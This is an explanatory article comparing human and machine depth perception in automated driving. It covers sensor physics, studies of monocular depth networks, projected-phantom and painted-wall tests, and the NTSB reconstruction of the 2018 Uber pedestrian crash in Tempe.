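# How machine-learned driving systems perceive differently from people, and how they fail in three-dimensional space

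## How people and driving systems build a three-dimensional scene

Machine-learned driving systems use models trained on recorded data to steer, accelerate and brake road vehicles. They sense the road with cameras, often with radar and, in many designs, with lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. The software uses these signals to estimate where other road users are, how fast they are moving and where they will be a few seconds later, and it chooses a path based on those estimates. Human drivers solve the same problem with two eyes and long experience. Because the methods differ, a scene that is easy for a person may be hard for a machine, and vice versa.

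Driving systems come in two classes. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it. An automated driving system does all the driving without human supervision, at least in some places and conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and speeds in which it should work.

Driving automation is usually rated on a scale from level 0 to level 5. In *Sensor Fusion*, Schoettle (2017) explains that a human monitors the road up to level 2 and the automated system monitors it from level 3 upward. At level 1, the car controls either speed or steering, and at level 2 it controls both. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no driver within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, and a level 5 car would need none anywhere.

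A car must ask the driver to take over early enough for the driver to respond, which limits how fast it can go. Schoettle calculated the maximum speed for a car whose longest-range sensor is a radar reaching 250 m, if the driver gets 10 seconds' notice and the car still has room to stop. On a dry road, the maximum was 75 km/h, falling to 40 km/h with 20 seconds' notice. Level 2 driver assistance avoids this limit by assuming that the driver is already watching.

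### Human depth cues

The image on the retina is flat, so the visual system has to infer distance from features of the image that vary with distance, called depth cues. The most important ones for driving are binocular disparity, position relative to the horizon, familiar size, motion parallax and looming.

Binocular disparity is the small difference between the views of the two eyes. It shrinks quickly with distance. If two points lie near a distance z and differ in depth by Δz, their disparity is roughly aΔz/z² radians, where a is the separation of the eyes. A person who can detect no disparity smaller than δ can therefore see no depth difference smaller than

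Δz ≈ δz²/a.

For a person whose eyes are 6.5 cm apart and whose disparity threshold is 30 arcseconds (1/120 of a degree), the smallest depth difference detectable from disparity is 5.6 cm at 5 m. At 50 m it is about 5.6 m, more than the length of an average car, and at 100 m it is about 22 m. Beyond about 450 m, this person could not use disparity to tell an object from the horizon.

Thirty arcseconds is a reasonable figure for the stereoacuity threshold of young adults. *Effects of Target Size and Test Distance on Stereoacuity* (Iwata, Fujimura and colleagues, 2016) reports average thresholds of about 45, 35 and 25 arcseconds at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 m in 24 people. Individuals vary far more than these averages do. *The Stereoscopic Anisotropy Develops During Childhood* reports thresholds from 1.4 to 365 arcseconds across 156 children and adults, and no measurable stereo vision in three others.

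The usefulness of so weak a signal on the road is disputed. *The Nature and Timing of Tele-Pseudoscopic Experiences* (Palmisano, Hill and Allison, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in a disused railway tunnel that counts against the long-held textbook claim that stereo vision stops helping after a few metres. Observers looked at pairs of small lights, the nearer one 40 m away, with disparity as the only information about the gap between them. The depth they reported kept increasing up to the largest gap the tunnel allowed, 248 m. This fits the formula above, which gives a disparity of about 290 arcseconds for a gap that large, nearly ten times the threshold. The experiment shows that people can use disparity at driving distances when the gap is very large and they have no other depth information.

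For *What happens next in dynamic natural scenes*, Song, Wee and Wolfe (2026) filmed real roads with two dashboard cameras 66 mm apart and showed the clips to 48 licensed drivers. After each two-second preview, the drivers picked which of five still images showed the scene two seconds later. They did slightly better with moving previews than with stills (28% correct against 26%), and on urban roads than on highways (28% against 25%). Showing each eye its own camera view made no detectable difference compared with showing the same view to both eyes or a view to only one eye. The task was hard (27% correct overall, against 20% for guessing) and tested distance only indirectly. However, it is the closest of these experiments to actual driving, and it suggests that drivers get most of their depth information from cues available to a single eye.

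Many of those cues depend on the ground. Sedgwick (2021), in *J. J. Gibson's "Ground Theory of Space Perception"*, traces the idea to the psychologist James J. Gibson, whose research during the Second World War examined how pilots judge space. A point of light in empty space could lie at any distance along the line of sight. But people live on a continuous surface, and each distance along it projects to a different place on the retina. Toward the horizon, the surface's texture looks finer and objects of the same kind look smaller. According to Gibson, the ground makes it possible to recover distance from a single image.

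The simplest version of this uses only the angle α between the horizon and the point where an object touches the ground. If the viewer's eyes are at height h above level ground, the object's distance is h/tan α. For a driver whose eyes are 1.2 m above the road, points 10 m, 50 m and 100 m ahead lie 6.8, 1.4 and 0.7 degrees below the horizon. People apply the rule with a consistent bias. *Do Explicit Estimates of Angular Declination Become Ungrounded* (Keezing and Durgin, 2018) reports that people exaggerate the angle by a factor of about 1.5 and so put distances at about 0.7 of their true value. The bias does little to impair their actions, because feedback from walking calibrates their movements to it.

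The horizon also helps show how tall an object is. As *Estimation of the Horizon in Photographed Outdoor Scenes by Human and Machine* explains, the horizon line crosses anything standing on the ground at the viewer's eye height. For the driver described above, it crosses every standing adult at about chest level, however far away they are. Both rules assume that the ground is level and that the point where the object touches it is visible. A hill crest can violate either assumption, and a parked car can hide the contact point.

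Familiar size is a cue to distance that depends on knowing how big an object usually is. An adult 1.7 m tall who spans one degree of the visual field is about 97 m away, while a child of 1.1 m who spans the same angle is 63 m away, so the cue is only as reliable as the viewer's guess about what the object is. *Familiar size affects the perceived size and distance of real objects* reports that such knowledge had an effect even when people viewed objects with both eyes, but the experiment presented the objects in isolation, without the shadows, perspective and neighbouring objects of a street.

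Motion parallax means that near things move across the view faster than far ones as the observer moves. The cue is reliable only for things that stand still. In *Scene-relative object motion biases depth percepts*, observers using one eye attributed most of a moving object's image motion to their own movement, and so misjudged its depth. Parallax is also weakest straight ahead. An obstacle on a collision course stays at nearly the same place in the view and gets bigger.

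That growth is called looming, and it can be used to estimate the time to contact. An object of width W at distance Z spans an angle θ of about W/Z. If the gap closes at speed V, the angle grows at a rate of about WV/Z². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives Z/V, the time to contact. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* credits this ratio, called tau, to the psychologist David Lee, and notes that it requires no prior estimate of distance, size or speed. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* relates Lee's own example of a driver following a car that suddenly brakes. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is 50 m ahead and the gap closes at 20 m/s. The car spans about 2.1 degrees, the angle grows by about 0.8 degrees per second, and the ratio is 2.5 seconds. The ratio gives the exact time to contact only if the closing speed stays constant.

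People need time to notice looming, the growth of an object's image as it approaches. Road-safety researchers, and courts reconstructing crashes, have commonly assumed that a driver notices a closing gap once the image expands faster than a fixed rate. *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* (Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 22 participants, who pressed a key when the image of a car, simulated at 20 or 40 m, began to approach. They responded at lower expansion rates when the image grew slowly, which a fixed threshold does not predict. A model in which the brain adds up the expansion signal over time fitted all but one participant better than a threshold model did. A slow approach from far away therefore takes longer to notice.

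### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

*Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides vehicle sensors into passive ones, such as cameras, which record energy already present in the surroundings, and active ones, such as lidar and radar, which emit energy and measure what comes back.

A camera maps each point in the world to a position in the image according to

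u = fX/Z,

where X is the point's sideways offset from the camera's axis, Z its distance along that axis, f the focal length in pixels, and u the horizontal position in the image. Only the ratio X/Z survives. Doubling both leaves u unchanged, and the same holds for height. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall at 50 m fills 34 pixels, and so does a figure 3.4 m tall on a billboard at 100 m. The image has lost its scale, and software must restore it from something else. Monocular depth estimation, the inference of distance from a single camera image, does so with regularities that a model has picked up from its training data.

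The ground rule also works for cameras, but like stereo vision, it becomes less accurate with distance. In the image from a camera 1.4 m above a flat road, with the same focal length, a point on the road 50 m away appears 28 pixels below the horizon. A one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 1.8 m at 50 m and about 7 m at 100 m. When braking tips the car's nose down slightly, the image can move by more than a pixel, so the software also needs a good estimate of where the horizon is. A pair of cameras can measure disparity directly, but Schoettle gives stereo cameras a realistic range of only about 100 m, compared with 150 m for a single camera.

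Lidar measures distance directly instead of inferring it. It emits a laser pulse, times the echo and multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of light. An echo from 100 m away returns after 667 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the result by 15 cm. Sweeping the beam over many directions produces a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points with gaps between them.

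The gaps between lidar points matter at long range. At the 0.1-degree resolution that Schoettle lists for lidar, neighbouring points are 17.5 cm apart at 100 m. A person 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall covers about 2.9 columns and 9.7 rows, or about 28 points. The count is about 112 at 50 m and only about seven at 200 m. These counts treat the person as a solid rectangle and assume that every pulse returns, so a real body gives fewer. Each point's position may be accurate to centimetres, but the cluster can still be too sparse to show whether it is a person, a post or a shrub.

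Radar measures range and speed together. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) explain in *SoK* that an automotive radar transmits a chirp, a signal whose frequency changes steadily, and multiplies it with the echo. The frequency of the product gives the range. Comparing successive chirps gives the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion toward or away from the sensor, and therefore the closing speed. No other common automotive sensor measures speed as directly, although radar measures only the motion along the line of sight. Radar is less precise about direction. Schoettle puts its angular resolution between 0.5 and 5 degrees, which corresponds to a width of 0.9 to 8.7 m at a distance of 100 m. At the coarse end, a car and a pedestrian in the next lane can merge into one return.

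The table gives Schoettle's approximate figures for 2017 hardware. They are more useful for comparing kinds of sensor than as a guide to any current product.

| | Measures directly | Horizontal field | Practical range | Angular resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human eyes | Light, color, disparity | About 120° with both eyes | 1,000 m or more by day; about 75 m under low beams | About 0.02° |
| Camera | Light, color | 45–90° | About 150 m (single), 100 m (stereo) | Varies widely |
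| Lidar | Distance | Up to 360° | About 200 m | About 0.1° |
| Radar | Distance, closing speed | 15–90° | About 250 m | 0.5–5° |

Weather affects the sensors differently. Pandharipande and colleagues show camera, radar and lidar recordings from various roads in sun, fog, rain, snow and darkness. Fog, rain and snow blur the camera images, and snowflakes fill the lidar data with dense false points. Radar is less affected, but its images are coarse even in clear weather.

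At night, a car with radar can sense farther than a human driver can see. Schoettle estimated the highest speed at which each could still stop within sensing range on a dry road. The limit was 85 km/h for an alert human using low-beam headlights and 210 km/h for a car with a 250 m radar. These figures assume that the driver or system recognises everything within range. Schoettle treats the likelihood of recognition as a separate issue, which depends more on the software that interprets the signals than on the range of the sensors.

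### From one frame to a braking command

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when an adult steps off the kerb 50 m ahead and starts to cross at 1.4 m/s. In a conventional driving system, the sensor data pass through a chain of separate modules.

The driving system first runs object detectors, which are learned models that mark objects in sensor data with a position, a size and a class. One detector takes the camera image and returns a rectangle around the person, the label "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A second takes the hundred or so lidar points and returns a three-dimensional box. The radar detects something at 50 m with a closing speed of about 15 m/s. Nearly all of that speed is the car's own, because the person is walking across the radar's line of sight.

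Sensor fusion combines these results into one estimate of the scene. Khan and colleagues distinguish two main strategies. Early fusion joins the data before detection, for instance by projecting the lidar points onto the camera image, so that one model can learn from color and distance together. It requires a lot of computation and knowing exactly how the sensors are aligned with one another. A misalignment of half a degree displaces the lidar points by 44 cm at 50 m, nearly the width of the person. Khan and colleagues use the term "early fusion" somewhat loosely, since their formula for it joins features that separate models have already extracted from each sensor, which other engineers would call intermediate fusion.

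In late fusion, each sensor's software detects objects separately, and the system then matches the results. It projects the lidar box into the image and treats it as the same object as the camera rectangle if the two overlap by more than a set threshold. This design is easier to build and to test in parts, but its designers must decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. If the car brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle, a false detection can stop it unnecessarily, but if it waits for two to agree, it can miss a person whom one sensor failed to detect. Khan and colleagues point out that the rules for reconciling sensors can also fail, and that an attacker can target them.

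Many systems put the combined result on a grid. A bird's-eye-view grid divides the ground around the car into cells and stores in each cell what the sensors indicate about that patch. Khan and colleagues describe camera-only systems that extract features from several images and project them onto such a ground plane. An occupancy grid stores an estimate of whether anything fills each cell, and some versions stack cells vertically to represent height. A square 100 m on a side needs 40,000 cells if each is half a metre wide. Occupancy grids are useful because they can mark an obstacle, such as a mattress on the road, even when the detector has no class for it. With camera data, the obstacle's placement depends on estimated depth, so a depth error puts it in the wrong cell.

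The system cannot tell from a single frame that the person is walking, so it keeps a track of each object, which is a running record that includes the object's speed and expected path. In each cycle, the software extrapolates every track, matches it to the new detections and corrects it. If the lidar completes ten sweeps a second, the person moves 14 cm between sweeps, which at 50 m is less than two columns of points. The tracker therefore needs several sweeps to estimate walking speed well. If it matches a detection of the person to the wrong track, or starts a new one, it loses some of the person's history.

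Prediction extends the tracks into the future. At its present speed, the car will reach the crossing point in 3.3 seconds. By then the person will have walked 4.7 m and may well be in the car's lane. Planning then selects a response. Pandharipande and colleagues split planning into choosing a route, choosing a behavior such as yielding, and computing a path that the car can physically follow. Control turns the path into commands to the brakes and steering.

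Schoettle's assumptions give a rough time budget for the whole chain. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds on a dry road, the car needs about 22 m to stop. That leaves 28 m, or 1.9 seconds of travel, for detection and tracking to stabilize before it must brake. A human with a reaction time of 1.6 seconds needs 38 m and has 0.8 seconds to spare. Schoettle found little published data on machine reaction times, so the half second is an estimate from conversations with people who knew such systems. The car has this advantage only if its modules identify the person correctly and early. Khan and colleagues stress that each module relies on the output of the one before it. A pedestrian missing from the detections is therefore usually missing from the plan too. An end-to-end driving model, a single learned model that maps sensor data to a planned path or to controls, removes most of these hand-offs.

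### Human sight by comparison

The fine resolution in the table applies only to a small central region of a driver's retina, which covers about two degrees of the view, so the driver has to keep shifting their gaze between the road ahead, the mirrors and people at the kerb. The rest of the scene comes from blurrier side vision and memory. Cameras and lidar cover their whole field many times a second. The Scientific American essay *Self-Driving Cars and Humans Face Inevitable Collisions* illustrates the difference with stop signs. People need the pause to look around. An automated car can scan the junction in a fraction of a second and might cross safely without stopping, but this would alarm everyone nearby, who would expect it to stop.

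Human drivers rely on expectation for much of what a machine gets from precise measurement. In 1938 Gibson and the engineer Laurence Crooks described driving as keeping the car inside a "field of safe travel", the region that a driver perceives as free of possible hazards. Its edges depend on what the driver thinks could happen. For example, a driver who notices feet beneath a parked van allows for a pedestrian stepping out. A detector may also have learned to mark partly hidden people, but how well it can infer a person from feet under a van depends on its training data.

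Human drivers are imprecise despite this knowledge. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, participants chose images that were, on average, 0.29 seconds too far in the future. Counting answers within one second of the right one as correct raised the score only to 62%, compared with about 52% for guessing. Sedgwick suggests that people may manage without a precise map by perceiving distances only when a particular action requires them, and otherwise relying on where things stand on surfaces and in relation to one another. A driver who brakes behind a lorry may never have estimated the gap in metres. The conventional driving system, however, has to assign a position and a speed to every object it tracks, and its planner works only from those numbers and the objects' labels.

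## Judging distance from a single image

A driving system without lidar gets much of its distance information from monocular depth estimation, which estimates distance from a single image. By 2019, neural networks could assign a plausible distance to every pixel of a street photograph, and most research aimed to make them more accurate. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) instead investigated which features of the photograph the networks used. They treated four published networks as black boxes, altering images in controlled ways and recording how the estimated distances changed. The images came from KITTI, a widely used set of recordings from a car fitted with cameras and a lidar.

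### What the networks relied on

Van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of some KITTI images and pasted them into empty lanes in others. As a real car drives away, its image shrinks and its wheels move up toward the horizon. The researchers made both changes together, and then each one alone, to imitate distances up to three times the original.

When size and position changed together, three of the four networks estimated the distance roughly correctly, and the fourth overestimated it. When only the position changed, the estimates were still roughly right, although more scattered and somewhat too long or too short. When only the size changed, none of the networks' distance estimates changed. A car shrunk to a third of its size, with its wheels at the same place in the image, got the same distance estimate as before. The networks were trained in different ways (some on video, some on stereo image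 pairs), so the training method probably does not explain the result.

The networks behaved as if they used the ground rule from the previous section, which in pixels takes the following form. Suppose a camera at height h looks horizontally along a level road. A point on the road at distance Z lies h below the camera's axis, so it appears fh/Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels. If y is the row of the image where an object meets the road, counted downward, then y − y_horizon = fh/Z, and therefore

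Z = fh/(y − y_horizon).

The rule works for any object that stands on the road, whatever its size. The alternative, judging distance by familiar size, uses Z = fH/s, where H is the object's real height and s is its height in pixels.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 m above the road, an object that meets the road 50 pixels below the horizon is 30 m away. The table shows the distance the rule gives for an object that is actually 30 m away when one of the rule's assumptions fails.

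| Situation | Pixels below the assumed horizon | Distance by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Level road, level camera | 50 | 30 m |
| Camera tilted up by 10 pixels | 60 | 25 m |
| Camera tilted down by 10 pixels | 40 | 37.5 m |
| Road ahead climbs at 1% | 40 | 37.5 m |
| Lowest visible edge is 1 m above the road | 17 | 90 m |

Ten pixels correspond to a tilt of only 0.6 degrees. Braking tilts the camera downward, which makes an obstacle seem farther away than it is, so the error is in the dangerous direction. A gentle slope has the same effect as a tilt if it begins just ahead of the car. The largest error comes from objects whose visible parts do not touch the ground, such as the side of a high trailer across the road. If the lowest visible edge is at camera height, it lies on the horizon and the rule puts the object infinitely far away. An overhanging load causes a smaller error. If pipes stick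 out 3 m behind a lorry's rear wheels, the rule may give the right distance to the wheels, but the pipes are 3 m closer.

### Tilted cameras and unfamiliar objects

Van Dijk and de Croon tested whether the networks corrected for camera tilt by locating the horizon in each image. They cropped images at different heights, which moved the horizon by up to 30 pixels and imitated a tilt of two to three degrees. They measured how far the horizon moved in each network's depth map, the image of estimated distances. It would move by the full amount if the network corrected completely for the tilt, and not at all if the network assumed a fixed camera. In all four networks, it moved part of the way. They report in the preprint that the horizon in the depth map of MonoDepth, the network they studied most closely, moved by about 71% of the shift in the cropped images and 60% of the small natural shifts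 in unaltered KITTI images.

The estimated distances of obstacles also changed with the crop. If a network corrected for 71% of a 10-pixel tilt and the remaining tilt affected the distance it calculated with the ground rule, it would estimate about 28 or 32 m for the object 30 m away, depending on the direction of the tilt. Without any correction, it would estimate 25 or 37.5 m. Even with the partial correction, the error grows with distance. The networks also underestimated sideways tilt.

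Because the ground rule does not depend on what an object is, a network that uses it should be able to judge the distance to anything that stands on the road. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, but MonoDepth did not reliably detect either, and the depth map showed flat road where they stood. It did detect a plain black triangle, at a distance that matched the triangle's lowest point.

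The researchers then removed parts of a car to find out what made the difference. The network still detected the car when its interior was missing, but not when its side or bottom edges were. They also varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge against 60 background scenes. With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the average estimated distance was within 10% of the estimate for a realistic shape. A white edge did not work, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. TU Delft's *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, a summary of the preprint, attributes missed objects to weak contrast with the road, but the result for the white edge suggests that the edge had to be dark, not just high in contrast.

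Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow underneath, so a dark edge reliably indicated an obstacle there. When van Dijk and de Croon added a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, the network detected both, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. The missed detections therefore seem to result from what the training images had in common. Van Dijk and de Croon left open whether the network does not use size for a similar reason or because of the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image but not at every scale.

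### Newer depth models

In 2023, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeated the tests on DPT, a transformer network, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other. DPT still used the point of contact with the ground, but relied on it less than MonoDepth did. An object's size improved DPT's estimates, although size alone was still not enough to give the right distance. DPT also handled tilt better and detected the fridge even when it had no shadow.

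Both networks still showed traces of the ground rule. When the test images contained only the middle of a car, both placed it about 2 to 4 m too far away. The rule predicts an error in this direction, because the car's lowest visible edge was higher in the image. DPT had also learned from a larger set of images from many different cameras, so its improvement over MonoDepth may come from its data rather than its architecture.

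Training sets have since grown much larger. According to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, the latest general-purpose depth models learn from tens of millions of images. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2025) tested 20 pre-trained vision models and found that human-like depth cues emerge in the more recent and larger ones. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) reported in a conference talk, *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, that networks trained on views from several positions, together with data on the camera's motion, match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape.

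Given these results, the best current models probably don't ignore size as completely as the 2019 networks did. But none of these works repeats the pasted-car experiment on a depth model from 2025 or 2026, or on the software of a production car. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies conflicts between cues using artificial scenes with two objects, in which size or vertical position can favor the wrong answer about which object is closer. Similar scenes with roads and vehicles could show how far the 2019 findings still hold.

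### Errors that people and networks share

People also misjudge distances in photographs, and they do so in consistent ways. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, compared 64 depth models with 742 people. The participants estimated the distance in metres to marked points in 654 photographs of rooms. They overestimated short distances and underestimated long ones. On average, their answers followed the curve

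judged distance ≈ 2.37 × (true distance)^0.543 − 0.81,

which turns 2 m into 2.6 m and 8 m into 6.5 m. They also judged points low in the picture to be closer. When two points were at the same true distance, people placed one at the bottom of the image more than 4 m closer than one at the top. This resembles the ground rule, applied where it does not hold.

Most of the networks had both biases in a weaker form, even though they had learned from physical measurements or geometry rather than human judgments. Some trained only on KITTI had the second bias reversed. Kubota and Fukiage also compared the errors point by point, using a correlation that removes the influence of the true distance. A correlation of 1 means two sets of errors follow the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated. Two random halves of the human group scored about 0.81 against each other. Most networks scored between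 0.15 and 0.2 against people, and the best reached about 0.4. Among the 31 networks that give distances in metres, the average correlation was 0.42 between networks and 0.19 between networks and people.

*Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (Kubota and Fukiage, 2025) extended the comparison to 652 street scenes from KITTI and tested 69 models. Both people and models underestimated the distance to the far end of a scene, and most models again shared part of the human error pattern. The most human-like models were moderately accurate, while the most accurate models made errors similar to each other's but different from people's. How closely a model's errors resembled people's in street scenes correlated only weakly (0.28) with how closely they did in indoor scenes. Kubota and Fukiage caution that a model can make human-like errors while using different cues from people.

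Experiments cited by van Dijk and de Croon suggest that people and the 2019 networks share only some distance cues. In one, people wearing prism glasses judged an object's distance by its angle below the horizon they expected, rather than below the visible one, so an unexpected tilt can mislead people as well. In another, the apparent size of cubes influenced people's distance estimates even though they did not know the cubes' true size and had other cues available, whereas the 2019 networks did not use apparent size in this way.

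People and networks both judge depth using shortcuts that usually work, and some of the shortcuts are the same. But the KITTI results suggest that better depth models will not necessarily make the mistakes that human drivers would expect.

### Projected phantoms

A flat picture of an object can give a camera nearly the same pixels as the object itself. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) used this in *Phantom of the ADAS* to deceive driver-assistance systems with "phantoms", images without depth, such as a figure projected onto the road. According to the abstract, cars braked, steered toward the oncoming lane and displayed notices about fake road signs. These phantoms are ordinary pictures that a person can also recognise, unlike patterns that an attacker optimises to deceive a particular model.

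In a later version of the paper, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested a Mobileye 630, an add-on unit that warns the driver, and a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's onboard computer. This time the phantoms appeared for only a fraction of a second. They report on their project page that Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, stopped the car in the middle of the road after a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard. A camera taking 30 frames a second would record the sign in about four frames.

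A real stop sign is flat too, so this case is not purely a failure to judge depth. The sign was false because it belonged to an advertisement and vanished almost at once. The researchers propose a defence that takes this into account, a model that examines a detected object's context, surface and reflected light. It distinguished phantoms from real objects with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiments treated commercial systems as black boxes, so they could not show whether the detector was wrong about the object or the software had a rule to brake on weak evidence because missing a real person would be worse. They also tested hardware from 2020 or earlier, so they do not establish how current cars would respond.

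### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y toward a wall that carried a picture of the road continuing behind it. The car hit the wall at 40 mph (64 km/h), while a Lexus with lidar from Luminar stopped in time, according to 98.7 The River's *SELF-DRIVING TESLA CRASHES INTO WALL PAINTED TO LOOK LIKE A ROAD* (2025). The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) identifies the Tesla's system as Autopilot, which requires a supervising driver, so the radio station's headline is wrong to call the car self-driving. The OECD entry classes the event as a hazard rather than an incident because the wall was a styrofoam test object and nobody was hurt.

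The ground rule explains why such a wall is difficult in a single image. Suppose the camera from the earlier example is 40 m from the wall, and a printed patch of road appears 15 pixels below the horizon. The rule gives a distance of 100 m for that patch. The illusion weakens as the car moves. At 20 m from the wall, the same patch is 30 pixels below the horizon and seems to be 50 m away, whereas a real patch of road would now be 80 m away. Software that compares successive frames could detect the discrepancy, but at 64 km/h the car would then be only about 1.1 seconds from impact. A human driver can also use binocular disparity. At 40 m, the wall and real road at 100 m differ in disparity by about 200 arcseconds, nearly seven times the threshold used in the previous section.

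Rober changed the vehicle, the software and the sensors at once, so his comparison cannot show how much of the difference in results was due to lidar. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) reports that the wall was one of six tests, and that the Tesla passed three while the lidar car passed all six. The site, which is sympathetic to Tesla, also objects that Rober did not use Autopilot properly.

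Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) reports that his 2022 Model Y failed to detect the wall and that he had to brake himself on every run. That car had the older Hardware 3 computer and software version 12.5.4.2, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s FSD 13 Faces Mark Rober Wall Test* (2025). MotorBiscuit reports that Paul's 2025 Cybertruck, with the newer Hardware 4 and version 13.2.8, stopped before the wall on both runs.

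The Model Y's failures show that Rober's result did not depend on his choice of Autopilot. The Cybertruck's stops show that a Tesla relying on cameras can detect a wall of this kind, at least sometimes. A car that stopped only half the time would stop twice in a row a quarter of the time. Paul's two vehicles differed in computer, software and camera position, and he ran the Cybertruck in the evening, when the printed road may have matched the real one less closely. Testing whether the software made the difference would require running both versions many times on the same car in the same light.

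## Two crashes in which the system lost track of a person

A car with lidar avoids most of the errors described so far, but its software still has to recognise an object as the same one it detected a moment ago. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, automated driving systems with lidar, radar and cameras each detected a pedestrian several seconds before hitting her. In Tempe, the system did not work out where the pedestrian was going. In San Francisco, it lost track of her after another car struck her, then drove on with her trapped underneath.

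### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 pm, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the experimental automated driving system that controlled the SUV, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot order recalls. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the data the system recorded.

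Herzberg was crossing the road from left to right where there was no crosswalk. The SUV was approaching in the right-hand through lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. The table shows how the system labelled her and what it predicted she would do.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Motion history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None yet | None |
| 5.2 | Other (first lidar detection) | None | Stationary |
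| 4.2 | Vehicle | Discarded | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | 0.3 seconds | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Discarded at each change | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Discarded | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | 0.1 seconds | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Discarded | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
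| 1.2 | Bicycle | Discarded | Fully in the SUV's path |

The system used an object's label to predict how it would move. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It made no such prediction for an object labeled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. For a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, the system could predict a path from the person's observed speed, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian", and it never gave Herzberg that label.

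A change of label also erased the motion history, and without it the system could not calculate her speed. If an object is at sideways position x₁ at time t₁ and at x₂ at time t₂, its sideways speed is

v = (x₂ − x₁)/(t₂ − t₁),

and its expected position T seconds later is x₂ + vT. After each change of label, the software had only one position to work with, and it assumed that v was zero. The lane widths and positions in the NTSB report imply that Herzberg was walking at about 1.6 m/s. At that speed, a prediction made 4.2 seconds before impact on the assumption that she was standing still was wrong by 6.7 m, or more than one and a half lanes.

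By then the lidar had been detecting her for a second. She had walked about 1.6 m in that time, far more than a typical lidar's measurement error. Extending a straight line through those positions would have been enough to predict, while the SUV was still about 80 m away, that she would walk in front of it.

Even when a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, at right angles to her real path. Because the software treated her as stationary, 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking toward. That plan became unworkable within 0.3 seconds.

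A person's sense of where something is going doesn't depend in this way on what they think it is. A driver who sees a dark shape crossing the road at night may take it for a cyclist, then for someone pushing a trolley, but still sees the same shape moving to the right. The driver can brake before deciding what it is. People can also respond to looming, the growth of an object's image as it approaches, without identifying the object.

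### The delay before braking

The system predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then began a deliberate delay in braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay started.

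The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the car could not avoid the crash within the limits Uber had set, and Uber had programmed it to respond in such cases only by sounding a warning and slowing gradually. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The SUV had already slowed somewhat for a planned right turn.

Without the delay, the SUV would still have reached the point of impact at roughly 50 to 55 km/h, because Uber's limits made braking force build up slowly. It was about 22 m away when the delay began. Its brakes could deliver about 9 m/s², enough to stop it in about 21 m if they acted instantly, but stopping within Uber's limits took about 42 m. The system therefore had to recognise the danger at least 2.2 seconds before impact. At that time, its latest prediction was that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

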